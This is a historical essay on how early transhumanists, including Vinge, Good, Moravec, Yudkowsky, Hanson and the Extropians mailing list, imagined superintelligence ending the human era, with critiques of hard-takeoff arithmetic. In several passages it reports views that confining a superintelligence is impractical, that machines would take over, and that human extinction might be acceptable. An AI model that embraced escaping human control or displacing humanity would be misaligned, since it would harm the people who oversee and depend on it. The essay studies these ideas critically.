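# Superintelligence as Humanity's Successor in Early Transhumanist Thought

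## Who expected machines to end the human era?

Between 1988 and 2001, a small circle of roboticists, science-fiction writers and amateur futurists argued that machines far more intelligent than people were coming, and that humans would then no longer be the ones to shape history. Some dreaded this, others welcomed it, and a few wanted it as soon as possible even if humanity did not survive. Most of the argument took place in and around transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond the biological limits of body, mind and lifespan.

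The biologist Julian Huxley proposed the word "transhumanism" in 1957, before the movement existed, as a name for the belief that the human species could transcend itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom recounts this in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), which is an insider's history because he helped to found one of the organisations it describes. Huxley's idea of transcendence involved "man remaining man", but some transhumanists of the 1990s no longer held that humans had to remain human.

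### The vocabulary

A posthuman is a being, descended from humans or built by them, whose capacities greatly exceed those of any present human. One proposed way to become posthuman is uploading, which means copying the structure and activity of a brain into a computer so that the mind continues there. Bostrom's procedure is to scan a brain in fine detail, reconstruct its network of neurons from the scan, and then run a model of the whole network on a powerful computer. Transhumanists disagreed about whether the person would survive this or only a copy would.

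A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every intellectual task. Speed alone may not be enough to produce one. In *Technological Singularity*, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He asked whether a dog could ever reach one human insight by thinking for a thousand years. In his fiction, Vinge called a superintelligence beyond human understanding a "Power", and the Extropians, the best-organised transhumanists of the decade, borrowed the term.

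For Vinge, the Singularity was the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which human models of the future stop working. He thought it could come from artificial intelligence, but also from computer networks that "wake up", biologists improving the brain, or people becoming so closely joined to their computers that the pair counted as superhuman. He used the term "intelligence amplification" for raising human intelligence with tools and interfaces instead of building a separate AI. A person could therefore expect the Singularity without expecting machines to replace people. Bostrom observes that many later writers use the word more narrowly, for the effects of self-improving AI.

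### Two precursors

Histories of the idea usually begin with John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped design the early electronic computers. The evidence is a single sentence by his friend Stanislaw Ulam. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary for the American Mathematical Society, Ulam (1958) recalled their conversation about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. The phrase comes from complex analysis, where an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value and so has no limit.

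That sentence is weak evidence that von Neumann predicted superintelligence. It follows his remark that future generations might lose interest in science, and neither passage mentions thinking machines. Vinge himself noted that von Neumann seemed to mean ordinary progress. The wording may also be inexact. In a letter to Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described his first draft as "written in haste", though he expected to have time for changes.

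I. J. Good, a British statistician who broke German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, is a much better precursor. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. The better machine could do the same again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

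The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said that nobody needed a machine as intelligent as a man, since having children was an easier way to make human brains. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for about double the cost. He wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he did not show that it had to. Each generation of machines might improve on its parent by less than the one before, in which case the series would level off.

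Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine built soon, for humanity's sake. His paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He also attached a condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The documentary filmmaker James Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote Good nearly always drop both sentences. Bostrom's history does omit them, while Vinge kept the condition. Barrat also found a biographical note that Good wrote in 1998, at eighty-two, for an award ceremony at which nobody read it aloud. In it Good suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

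### The Extropians and their neighbours

Neither man started a movement. One began in 1988, when two graduate students in California, Max More and Tom Bell (who wrote as T. O. Morrow), put out a magazine named *Extropy*. They meant the title as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. More wrote in *Re: Re-crafting the extropian image* (2001) that they made fifty photocopies of the first issue and gave them to anyone who would take them. In *Extropy magazine* (2001), he recalled that the print run had grown to around 4,000 by the time they stopped printing.

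The magazine ran to 17 issues, and the idea of machines as humanity's heirs appeared in it almost from the start. Reboil's *Extropy*, an online index, lists a review of *Mind Children* in the second issue, written by More under his original surname, O'Connor. In that 1988 book, the roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed intelligent robots as humanity's offspring and successors. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* includes *Mind Children* in a list of ten basic books, along with Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* and Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*. Rand's inclusion reflects the Extropians' libertarian leanings. One of their founding principles was "spontaneous order", the belief that people coordinate best without central direction.

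More and Bell also founded the Extropy Institute, a non-profit organisation. The Institute's own notice, *Re: membership?* (More, 1998), dates its founding to 1992, though some later accounts date it to 1990. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, gave the keynote at its 1995 conference, and Eric Drexler, the leading theorist of nanotechnology (machinery built atom by atom), gave it in 1997 to an audience of 165. A reporter for The Observer (1995) visited a gathering in a crowded Culver City apartment and found programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians.

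The email list, which dates from 1991, mattered more than the meetings. Most people who considered themselves Extropians never met another one, as the sociologist James Hughes noted in *The Politics of Transhumanism*. Hughes estimated that thousands of people subscribed to the list over the decade. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which announced a searchable archive, reported about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. Bostrom remembers the neuroscience student Anders Sandberg, the economist Robin Hanson and the cryptographer Hal Finney as being among the more thoughtful regulars. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, was posting there by 1996.

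A few people sustained discussion on the mailing list. When members debated in 1997 whether to charge for access, Lee Daniel Crocker (1997), in *Re: New option*, pointed out that anyone could set up a mailing list for free and that subscribers wanted "the time and attention of a few people", whom he named. Traffic could also fall very low. The statistics that Wilson (1994) forwarded to another list in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23* show 24 messages from 21 people for a stretch of late May and early June.

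Two later organisations drew supporters from the same public. Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998. They wanted it to include transhumanists of all political views and to make the movement more academically respectable, without the "cultishness" that critics had seen in earlier groups. By 2005 it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky co-founded in July 2000, had the much narrower aim of bringing about the Singularity by building an AI. Yudkowsky called people who shared this goal Singularitarians. That year he defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works towards it.

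These numbers are small, but they still overstate how many people expected machines to end the human era. The Extropy Institute promised its members articles on life extension, smart drugs, electronic money and the abolition of income tax, and More's *Extropy Institute information* (1997) listed artificial intelligence as one of half a dozen goals. Bostrom reports that transhumanists were divided on the Singularity. Some thought it likely, while others expected that AI would never bring any very sudden change. The people who expected it were a minority, perhaps a large one, within a movement of a few thousand. Their later influence came from who they were and whom they persuaded. Several of them are still arguing about the future of AI. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes a recent online debate on the subject between More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and the artist Natasha Vita-More,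 all regulars of the old list.

### Four claims

People who wrote about the Singularity in these years tended to run together four separate claims:

1. Superhuman AI is coming.
2. Its arrival ends human-led history.
3. This is good even if humans vanish.
4. People should hasten it.

None of these claims follows from the one before, and people differed in how many they accepted. The transhumanists who expected no sudden change from AI did not go on to predict the end of human-led history. According to Vinge, Drexler accepted the first claim, that superhuman intelligence was near, but not the second, since he thought people could confine such machines and use their results safely.

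Vinge thought it impractical to confine a superintelligent machine, and he thought competition between nations and companies would carry the technology forward even if every government feared it. He asked how bad the posthuman era could be and answered "pretty bad", and he admitted that he would rather view these events from a thousand years away than from twenty. He suggested research on intelligence amplification in the hope of a gentler transition, and his advice was more about the direction of the change than its speed. He could also imagine a golden age, but he did not argue that the disappearance of humanity would be a good outcome.

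Moravec most clearly held the third claim, because he saw robots as children who would rightly inherit the world. In 1998, Good also expected machines to take over, but he took the opposite view of this outcome and compared humanity to lemmings.

Yudkowsky offers the sharpest contrast with Vinge on whether to hurry. On 18 November 1996, his post *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996) told the Extropians list about two new web pages that he thought were of interest to all humans on Earth. The post included an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" But wanting speed does not show indifference to human survival. Good had wanted speed in 1965 because he thought people would die out without the machine.

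### Three ways for human history to end

The second claim is also ambiguous. Vinge's most famous forecast, which Bostrom quotes, was that shortly after superhuman intelligence is created, "the human era will be ended". That could mean that humans no longer direct events, can no longer predict them, or no longer exist. Vinge meant each of these at different points in the same essay.

Vinge argued most firmly that the human era would end in the sense that humans would no longer direct events. An ultraintelligent machine would not be humankind's tool, he wrote, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. Rabbits and chimpanzees have survived alongside humans, so a species can lose its say in what happens without dying out. In the best future Vinge could picture, people who chose to stay as they were would be well treated and might even appear to be the masters. Some of them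 might not notice that humans no longer decided the course of history.

Losing the ability to predict the future is a limit on human knowledge, and in principle it could happen while people stayed in charge. Vinge described science-fiction writers running into "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to write about the coming decades. Good hoped for a docile machine, and in the same paper he declined to forecast what its descendants would be like, since ultraintelligent designers would create them: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Von Neumann's remark, if Ulam remembered it correctly, also fits best as a claim about the limits of prediction.

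Vinge mentioned human extinction as one possibility but did not think it the most frightening. He was more disturbed by the idea of minds roughly equal to ours surviving as components of larger ones, with some components so single-minded that a doctor of the 1990s would have put them in a mental hospital. His fondest hope, that humans would become their own successors, also makes extinction harder to define. If everyone uploaded or rebuilt themselves over a few generations, *Homo sapiens* would be gone although nobody had been killed. Whether to call that the end of humanity depends on whether an upload is the same person as the original.

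The difference matters most for people who wanted to reach the Singularity quickly. The more strongly they believed that no one could predict what came after it, the less they could claim to know about whether humans would survive or whether anything that replaced them would be good. Within a few lines of a 1996 post, Yudkowsky presented a page on the futility of discussing life after the Singularity and told readers to get there quickly. To hold both positions, he needed a reason to expect a good result that did not depend on predicting what came after.

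## Why compare superintelligence with the emergence of Homo sapiens?

The belief that nobody could predict what would follow the Singularity rested on the idea that superhuman minds would compare to people roughly as people compare to other animals. Their arrival would then be an event on the scale of the emergence of *Homo sapiens*, and people would understand it about as well as apes understood the first humans.

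Vinge first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982 and put the idea into print in *Omni* magazine the following January. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces the passage, in which he expected a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He also complained that writers who set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. He meant the black hole as a loose metaphor. In a 1998 reply to a set of commentaries, Vinge explained that he had in mind a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it, without anything becoming infinite.

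### Solving problems in the head

In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote of a change "comparable to the rise of human life on Earth", and his reason for the comparison concerned how problems are solved. Natural selection tries solutions out in the world, which, in his phrase, "acts as its own simulator". Suppose that some bears move into colder country. The few with slightly thicker fur are more likely to survive and breed, and after many generations the whole population has thick coats. Each round of testing takes a generation, and the animals that fail die.

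A person who moves to the same country can imagine herself in a thin coat and in a thick one, and sew the thick one within a week. She tests both in her head, where a bad idea does no harm. Vinge thought this ability lets people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. He expected machines to run the same kind of "what-if" much faster still. He concluded that the new era would differ from the human past as radically as humans differ from "the lower animals".

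The argument works best for problems that somebody already knows how to model. The woman with the coat knows what cold does to her. But a chemist who wants to know whether a new drug damages the liver has to test it on living cells, and thinking faster won't make the cells respond sooner. Vinge wrote "many problems", not all, but he did not ask how many of the important ones depend on slow experiments like this.

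Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated another step of Vinge's idea on the Extropians list that September. Hanson doubted the link between thinking speed and progress. He pointed out that progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran no faster, and that computers had then become enormously faster within a century while the rate of progress barely changed. Finney answered that simulation tools probably make little difference below a certain threshold, and that computers might not have reached it.

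That is a fair answer about computers, but it doesn't answer Hanson's point about brains, which Vinge had used as his model. If people kept increasing their lead over other animals without thinking any faster, then something besides quick simulation produced much of that lead. Language is an obvious candidate, because it lets everyone else use the result of one person's trial.

### Faster minds and better minds

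Vinge's distinction between weak superhumanity, which is only faster, and strong superhumanity, which is better in kind, raises a similar difficulty. His example of the weak form was a mind that thought a million times faster than the people guarding it, so that it could do a year of thinking in about half a minute. Such a mind is like a chess player who gets a month for every move while her opponent gets a few seconds. She would beat many people who beat her now, but she would still be the same player. In a 1998 message to the list, Vinge classed the simplest version of uploading as weak superhumanity. Uploaded people would look superhuman to everyone outside, but they "would not become much greater within themselves".

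Vinge explained the strong kind with the example of a fast-thinking dog, which would lack the necessary concepts however much time it had. He suspected that people also lack some concepts that extra time would not supply. He admitted that it was hard to say what a strongly superhuman mind would be like, but his best guesses concerned communication. Such minds might exchange thoughts over channels that carry far more information than speech, copy and merge parts of themselves, and enlarge or shrink their self-awareness to suit the problem.

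The essay's argument from natural selection does not fully support its conclusion. The argument concerns speed, so it can establish at most weak superhumanity. The conclusion, a gap like that between humans and animals, requires strong superhumanity, because a person does not outthink a dog by having a quicker brain. Finney supplied part of the missing argument in 1998. He wrote that machine simulations could also be larger, more complex and more detailed than anything a human mind can hold, and he gave the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that had beaten the world champion the year before. But Deep Blue examined positions that any chess player could have examined given enough time, so it was an extreme case of weak superhumanity at one task.

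### What a better mind would have more of

On 3 December 1996, Yudkowsky tried to explain what the difference in kind might be by quoting to the list a definition of smartness from one of his new web pages. It measured smartness by what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can comprehend and what it can invent. A hard sudoku illustrates the differences. It is obvious that a row cannot hold two sevens. A clever elimination becomes obvious in retrospect, when a friend points it out. Many people can comprehend a page-long solution by following it line by line, although they could never have invented it.

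Minds seem able to understand more than they can invent. Yudkowsky compared this gap to an open question in computer science, whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose answers it can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger, but nobody has proved it.

This definition gives some meaning to the ladder that people commonly imagine running from dog to ape to Neanderthal to modern human. Those on higher rungs can invent more and also understand more of what they are shown. A chimpanzee can learn to fish for termites by watching another chimpanzee, but it can't learn long division from any demonstration. A being one rung above people would have ideas that people could not understand even after patient explanation. But we have to infer the Neanderthals' thinking from bones and tools, so nobody can say with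 much confidence how far below us they stood, or whether they stood below us at all.

Yudkowsky called a step up in intelligence a "Perceptual Transcend". Everything that was comprehensible becomes obvious in retrospect, and everything that was inventable becomes obvious. He pictured the mind as building structures out of "semantic primitives", units that it handles whole. In a Perceptual Transcend, the structures of one generation become the primitives of the next.

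Learning to read is a small version of this. A child spells out S, T, O, P and assembles the word, while an adult driver sees it at once, and most adults could not avoid reading it if they tried. Yudkowsky wrote that a mind one such step beyond present humans could perceive all of human knowledge in a single flash, as people now take in a picture.

He admitted that he had invented the idea "over the course of maybe thirty seconds", and he called it an open question whether a mind would go on to build qualitatively new structures on top of its new primitives. The question matters because a Power would be beyond human comprehension only if it had ideas that could not be broken down into ones humans can understand. The driver reads far faster than the child, but she can read the sign aloud and the child will understand it. Similarly, a Power that only handled human ideas in bigger blocks would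 be quick and well informed, but people could still ask it to slow down and explain.

Yudkowsky (1998) gave a more persuasive example in *Singularity Analysis*, the visual cortex, which lets people see the shape of a room without calculating anything. People have no equivalent for computer code, so programmers work through it symbol by symbol, much as someone who had never pictured a triangle would have to learn geometry. An AI with a "codic cortex" would perceive a program directly. Yudkowsky also thought a mind could gain by breaking ideas down more finely. Six billion people who know a trillion words between them may still lose to a mind that has heard only a hundred words but has worked out the idea of a letter.

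Intelligence might also stop rising at about the human level. Yudkowsky conceded in the same paper that all humans operate at about the same level, that this level could be a bottleneck for minds in general, and that it would be a reasonable guess for where AIs might stall. He replied that humans do not wire their own brains. Genes and growth do, and evolution stops enlarging a brain when the food needed for extra neurons reduces the number of offspring more than the neurons increase it. The human level may therefore reflect a limit on available energy. This seems right, but it removes only one reason to expect intelligence to stop just above our level.

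### Would anyone understand a Power?

In a later overview of his work, Yudkowsky listed the "Event Horizon" as one of three main schools of thought about the Singularity. A black hole's event horizon is the boundary beyond which no light or other signal can reach an outside observer. The historical equivalent would be the point past which people cannot forecast, because smarter minds are making the decisions. Foresight Institute's *AIs* connects this school to the dog argument, because "we're the dogs when compared to the AIs." Vinge made his strongest statement of the idea in an interview passage that Elon University reproduces, where he said that things were "completely unknowable beyond that point."

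Damien Sullivan (1996), in *PHIL: Counter-Yudkowsky*, thought that belief in Powers intrinsically beyond human understanding was no more than religious faith. He based his argument on the universal Turing machine, a simple idealised computer that can carry out any computation that any other computer can, with enough time and memory. Many people seem able to act as one by following rules with pencil and paper. A Power might think faster than a human or hold more in mind at once, but these would be differences of degree, like those between a Pentium and the 8086, an Intel chip from 1978. A difference in kind would be like the one between a computer and a wristwatch, and Sullivan saw no evidence of such a gap above us. He believed that no Power could do anything that an open-minded person could not understand, "given time and data".

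He also had an answer to the Perceptual Transcend. If every theorem that humans have ever proved were obvious to a newborn Power, it would start further out along the branches and quickly explore several new layers, but a patient human might still be able to learn those new truths.

The next day Yudkowsky replied with a thought experiment about a man who has lost his visual cortex and cannot even remember what seeing was like. The man could comprehend a picture by M. C. Escher, the artist of impossible staircases, "but only intellectually", as a puzzle about which constraints fit together. In the same way, Yudkowsky argued, a Power might casually invent something that would take a human with unlimited memory billions of lifetimes to trace. By 3 December he was calling Turing equivalence "practically irrelevant" if a human could simulate a Power's basic concepts only through billions of years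 of labour.

A digital photograph is a smaller example. Someone with a pencil and the right instructions could calculate the colour of every pixel from the numbers in the file. At one pixel a minute for eight hours a day, a picture of twelve million pixels would take her about 68 years. She could finish with a correct list of colours and still not know that the picture showed her mother.

Yudkowsky was right that universality in Sullivan's sense guarantees very little in practice. A person can carry out every step of a process without understanding it, and may die before the last step. But his figure of billions of years, for which he offered no calculation, applies only to someone who has to go through all the steps, and people rarely understand things that way. A meteorologist explains a storm without following each molecule, and a student learns in a year the calculus that mathematicians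 took generations to work out. The dispute depends on whether a Power's thoughts would have short summaries that a human could follow. Neither man had an argument that settled this, and Sullivan had admitted in his first post that "'I' may never know if I'm wrong."

### Ants, butterflies and chess players

Hal Finney suggested in a July 1998 post, which he repeated that September, that people might predict some simple things about Powers "without coming anywhere close to truly understanding" them. He was answering the argument that posthumans will be to humans as humans are to insects, and that we therefore cannot understand them. Insects probably do not understand anything, he wrote, but evolution has given them a working model of their surroundings. A butterfly finds flowers and avoids large animals, including humans. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have done very well alongside people.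 None of these insects grasps what a human is, but their models predict human behaviour at the level of detail that matters to them.

Finney's argument is the most useful contribution to the debate because it separates sharing a mind's thoughts from predicting its behaviour. But it is easy to rely on too heavily, because his examples are species that survived. The dodo had an adequate model of Mauritius until sailors landed at the end of the sixteenth century, and it was extinct within about a hundred years. Natural selection could adjust the cockroach's behaviour to people over a very long time. Humans facing a rapid change would not have that time, although if Vinge was right about simulation, they could do in their heads some of what selection did for the cockroach.

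People might be able to predict the result of a smarter being's actions without predicting the actions themselves, as in chess. A club player facing a world champion cannot reliably predict his next move, or she would be playing at his level. She can still predict that she will lose, but this depends on knowing that he wants to win. To make a similar forecast about a Power, people would first have to know its goals, which they cannot learn by comparing levels of intelligence.

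Hanson thought that any creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong claim of unknowability, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He pictured a superhuman whose conscious part was not much deeper than a person's but drew on a vast unconscious organisation. To an observer, it would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition.

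Sullivan told the list that such beings already existed, in the form of companies. No single person fully understands a Boeing 747, and a chief executive's decisions draw on more prior processing than one person could do. If superhuman achievement was the test, he wrote, "the Singularity happened already." SF Encyclopedia notes a related suggestion, that earlier versions of our culture could not have predicted present-day networked life. If that is right, unpredictability does not make superintelligence a unique event, since a medieval peasant could not have foreseen the stock exchange either, and people built it without a superhuman mind.

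Another subscriber, Michael Lorrey, concluded that the Singularity is a horizon people never reach, because they become cleverer as they approach it and can see further. Vinge agreed that it might look like that to someone who was being enhanced. He still preferred the word "Singularity" because he expected a change about as large as that from a chimpanzee to a human. He wrote that one could call a child just an enhanced embryo, but the change is so great that "horizon" seems the wrong name for it.

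By then Vinge had reduced his formal claim to the modest one that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued, and that the progress that followed would be "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson, who had organised the discussion hoping to examine something more specific, gave up. As far as he could tell, Vinge meant only that big changes would come with superhumans. This was a little unfair, since "less understandable" is a real claim about the future. But it is far weaker than "completely unknowable" and leaves room for the sort of forecasting Finney had in mind.

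### From a large change to a good one

The comparison is reasonably sound as a claim about how large the change could be. One species with somewhat better minds than its relatives remade much of the planet, so a further step of the same kind could plausibly do as much. The support is thin because there is only one past case, and the claim applies only if superintelligent minds are possible.

The emergence of humans also differs from the expected emergence of superintelligence in one important way, which is that no ape set out to build a human. Apes could not choose what humans would want or ask them to explain themselves, while people building a superintelligence might manage both. Vinge saw the first difference, writing "We are the initiators" and adding that even the largest avalanche starts with something small. In the later overview, Yudkowsky still begins from the rise of *Homo sapiens*,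 although he calls everything he produced up to 2002 completely obsolete. There he argues that a mind able to rewrite itself will tend to keep its original motives, as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. If so, a superintelligence's motives can be predicted from the ones it started with, and they are probably the most important fact about life past the horizon.

The comparison also doesn't settle what happens to everyone else. Humans wiped out some species, farmed others, and barely affected bacteria. The physicist Michael Nielsen raised the example of bacteria in 1998, and Vinge accepted that people and superhumans might live in the same place without either dominating the other. He even thought people might take a superintelligence for another force of nature.

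People have reason to be glad that humans emerged, but species that humans drove to extinction, such as the dodo, had no such reason. In the new comparison, superintelligence takes the place of humans, so being glad of the first event gives people no reason to welcome the second. Vinge thought the new era "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", which he believed assumes separate minds with narrow links between them. If he was right, enthusiasts could not call the outcome good in the ordinary sense, any more than pessimists could call it bad. Still, Yudkowsky's case that the Singularity was both good and nearly inevitable made Vinge want to say "Yes, yes!", and he remarked that many successful ideologies had combined those two claims, whether or not they were true.

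Yudkowsky had a separate reason for optimism. He thought a mind able to question all its goals would work out what is really worth doing and do it. The history of dogs, apes and humans gives little support to that idea. Sullivan had asked him why the meaning of life should be the same for every observer, using a less intelligent animal as his example: "My meaning of a chicken's life is to feed me."

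## How fast was it supposed to happen, and have the forecasts held up?

Yudkowsky wanted people to hurry towards the Singularity, but he thought its last stage would speed up on its own. In *Staring Into The Singularity*, a web page he announced in November 1996, he argued that computers would go from human-level ability to unlimited power within a few years. The argument extends Moore's law, the observation that the power of computer chips doubles about every two years.

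### Infinitely many doublings in four years

Yudkowsky had already given the list a short version on 16 November, two days before the announcement. He wrote that computer power doubles every two years, then revised this to every two "subjective" years, meaning years as the researcher experiences them. For human researchers, a subjective year is the same as a calendar year, but a computer doing research at double speed gets through two subjective years in one calendar year.

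Suppose that computers match human researchers today. They need two years to double their speed. They now think twice as fast, so the next two years of work take them only one. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 4

Each term covers half the time left before the four-year mark, so the total never exceeds four years, even though the doublings never end. After *t* years the computers run 4/(4 − *t*) times as fast as at the start. That gives 2 after two years, 4 after three and 8 after three and a half, and at four years the formula divides by zero. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, as Yudkowsky told the list. Ordinary exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time, never reaches one.

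The argument stayed much the same over the next few years, but the dates moved. On 28 November 1996, Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, forwarded to the list a letter in which he used a doubling time of eighteen months, so that infinity came after three years instead of four. He put the human brain at 10^17 operations per second and current computers at 10^12. Closing that gap, a factor of 100,000, takes nearly seventeen doublings, which puts equality around 2021 and the end of the series around 2025, the year he gave. By September 1998 the essay had computers reaching human equivalence in about 2035. A later version, which Papworth (2005) quoted on her blog in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, again gives 2021 as the year in which "the numbers match", meaning that computers equal the brain. If the first doubling after that takes two years, the series ends in 2025.

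Yudkowsky never fully trusted the argument. In the same 1996 letter, he called it "actually totally implausible". He wrote that it was too optimistic because a dish of bacteria does not outweigh the world after four days of doubling, and too pessimistic because bacteria can't think. Others repeated the argument with fewer doubts. The *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)* describes processing power doubling and the time halving "with each iteration", aided by nanotechnology.

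### When part of the work does not speed up

Engineers have to make a chip as well as design it. Suppose the first doubling takes eighteen months of design and six months of manufacture, and that design time halves with each doubling while manufacturing time stays the same. The first doubling still takes two years, the second takes fifteen months, and the third takes ten and a half.

| Doublings completed | Years needed if everything speeds up | Years needed if six months of each doubling do not |
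|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| 10 | just under 4 | 8 |
| 20 | just under 4 | 13 |

In the last column, speed never becomes infinite. The thinking time shrinks to almost nothing, and each doubling then takes slightly more than six months while the process continues. A small fixed delay therefore removes the singularity in the mathematical sense. The difference might not matter much to people living through it, because computers would still become a thousand times faster in eight years and a million times faster in thirteen, compared with twenty and forty years at the ordinary rate of one doubling every two years.

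The other assumption to change is that every doubling is equally hard. Before Yudkowsky posted his series, Robin Hanson had suggested that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky answered that recursive Moore's law would outrun any task "no matter *how* it scales up", but this is wrong. If each doubling needs twice as much thinking as the last, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, and every doubling takes two years. If each needs three times as much, they take two years, then three, then four and a half. The series has a finite limit only when the difficulty less than doubles each time. If it rises by fifty per cent per step, for example, the limit is eight years.

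*Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay marking twenty years since Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, states the same condition in general form, that capabilities must accumulate faster than difficulties increase. Nobody on the list in 1996 had measured either rate. Hanson replied the next day that Yudkowsky would need "a bit more detailed argument" for the subjective years, and added that computer power is not the same as smartness.

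### The objections of 1998

Hanson returned to the series two years later, telling the list on 18 September 1998 that it was the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. He said it seemed to assume that hardware improves in proportion to the thinking that goes into it. If that meant the thinking of all humanity, hardware should have improved during the long period when the population grew but there were few or no computers. If it meant only the thinking of people who design hardware, doublings should have become quicker as their profession grew, and as far as he knew they had not. He also doubted that hiring twice as many researchers the next year would double the pace.

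Hanson's examples are better evidence about adding researchers than about speeding them up. Ten people who share a problem have to divide it and explain their results to one another, which one person thinking ten times faster would not have to do. Fast minds might therefore still do what large teams had failed to do.

Sullivan made a different objection the same day. He wrote that engineers already used one generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, and probably could not manage without them. This had so far produced exponential growth. He could see computers taking over more of the work, but he did not see why that should make the growth explosive.

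Yudkowsky gave up most of the argument within hours. He replied that he had meant the series to illustrate positive feedback, and that as an actual scenario it "does not describe a plausible situation". He still defended it as a lower bound, since it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any gain in intelligence beyond speed. Hanson answered that a scenario could leave those out and still be far too optimistic in other ways. He was right, because a lower bound has to include everything that might slow the process down. Yudkowsky later dropped the connection to Moore's Law altogether, and he writes on his website that the kind of Singularity he works on "has little to do with" it.

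The exchange came near the end of a larger debate, which began when Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and the list then argued for two weeks. In his own comment, Hanson pointed out that learners usually learn the easiest and most valuable things first. Students learn how to learn, but the benefit of more schooling eventually declines, and factory workers improve more slowly the longer they do a job. Computer tools had made engineers far more productive for decades without accelerating Moore's law, because their tasks had also become harder.

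Hanson's economic objection was that a smarter or faster workforce lowers the cost of some kinds of production only once, so world output jumps and then returns to its old growth rate. For growth to keep accelerating, each gain has to make the next one come sooner. He accepted that a larger economy may well grow faster, but that would have been true for thousands of years, so it gave no reason to expect anything beyond the historical trend.

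Max More thought human-level AI would certainly come, but he doubted that it would change the world quickly, because a superintelligence would still need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and companies. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Another contributor, Alexander Chislenko, distrusted forecasts that extended past trends. He had once worked out with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Chislenko also thought that if programmers could model a small insect now, a million times more computing power would by itself only let them model many insects at very high speed.

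Vinge still thought the transition would be very fast. He hoped to be wrong, since a slow one would be "ever so much safer".

The historical trend does little to settle the date, since Hanson's own extrapolations from it differ by roughly a century. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998), he distinguished a slow mode of growth, in which people's impatience to consume limits investment, from a fast mode, in which only the world's total wealth does. Past trends suggested a switch to the fast mode in about another century and a half. But Hal Finney reminded the list that Hanson had also fitted a curve to the world economy's past doubling times, which suggested that the economy might be doubling every two years within a few decades. Finney added that it was hard to give such a curve much credence without a model of why the change should happen.

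### Thorstad's case against a runaway

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most systematic version of these objections in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). He is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence, but he denies that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeded ours by several orders of magnitude. He thinks the falsity of this growth claim "should be uncontroversial".

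Thorstad begins with how much growth the hypothesis requires. At two per cent a year, a quantity takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even one that doubles every two years takes twenty. Many advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity on a definite date, as Yudkowsky's series does. In a model Bostrom published in 2014, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad argues that such claims need extraordinary evidence, because quantities that grow hyperbolically for a while usually level off. His best example is a 1960 forecast that extended the hyperbolic growth of world population to an infinite number of people in 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.

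Thorstad next argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish that are easiest to catch go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved by the American regulator, compared with less than one by the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen from 1971 to 2014, and Moore's law continued over that period only because companies put far more labour and money into it. He adds that artificial researchers would face the same problem, since the easy discoveries would already be gone.

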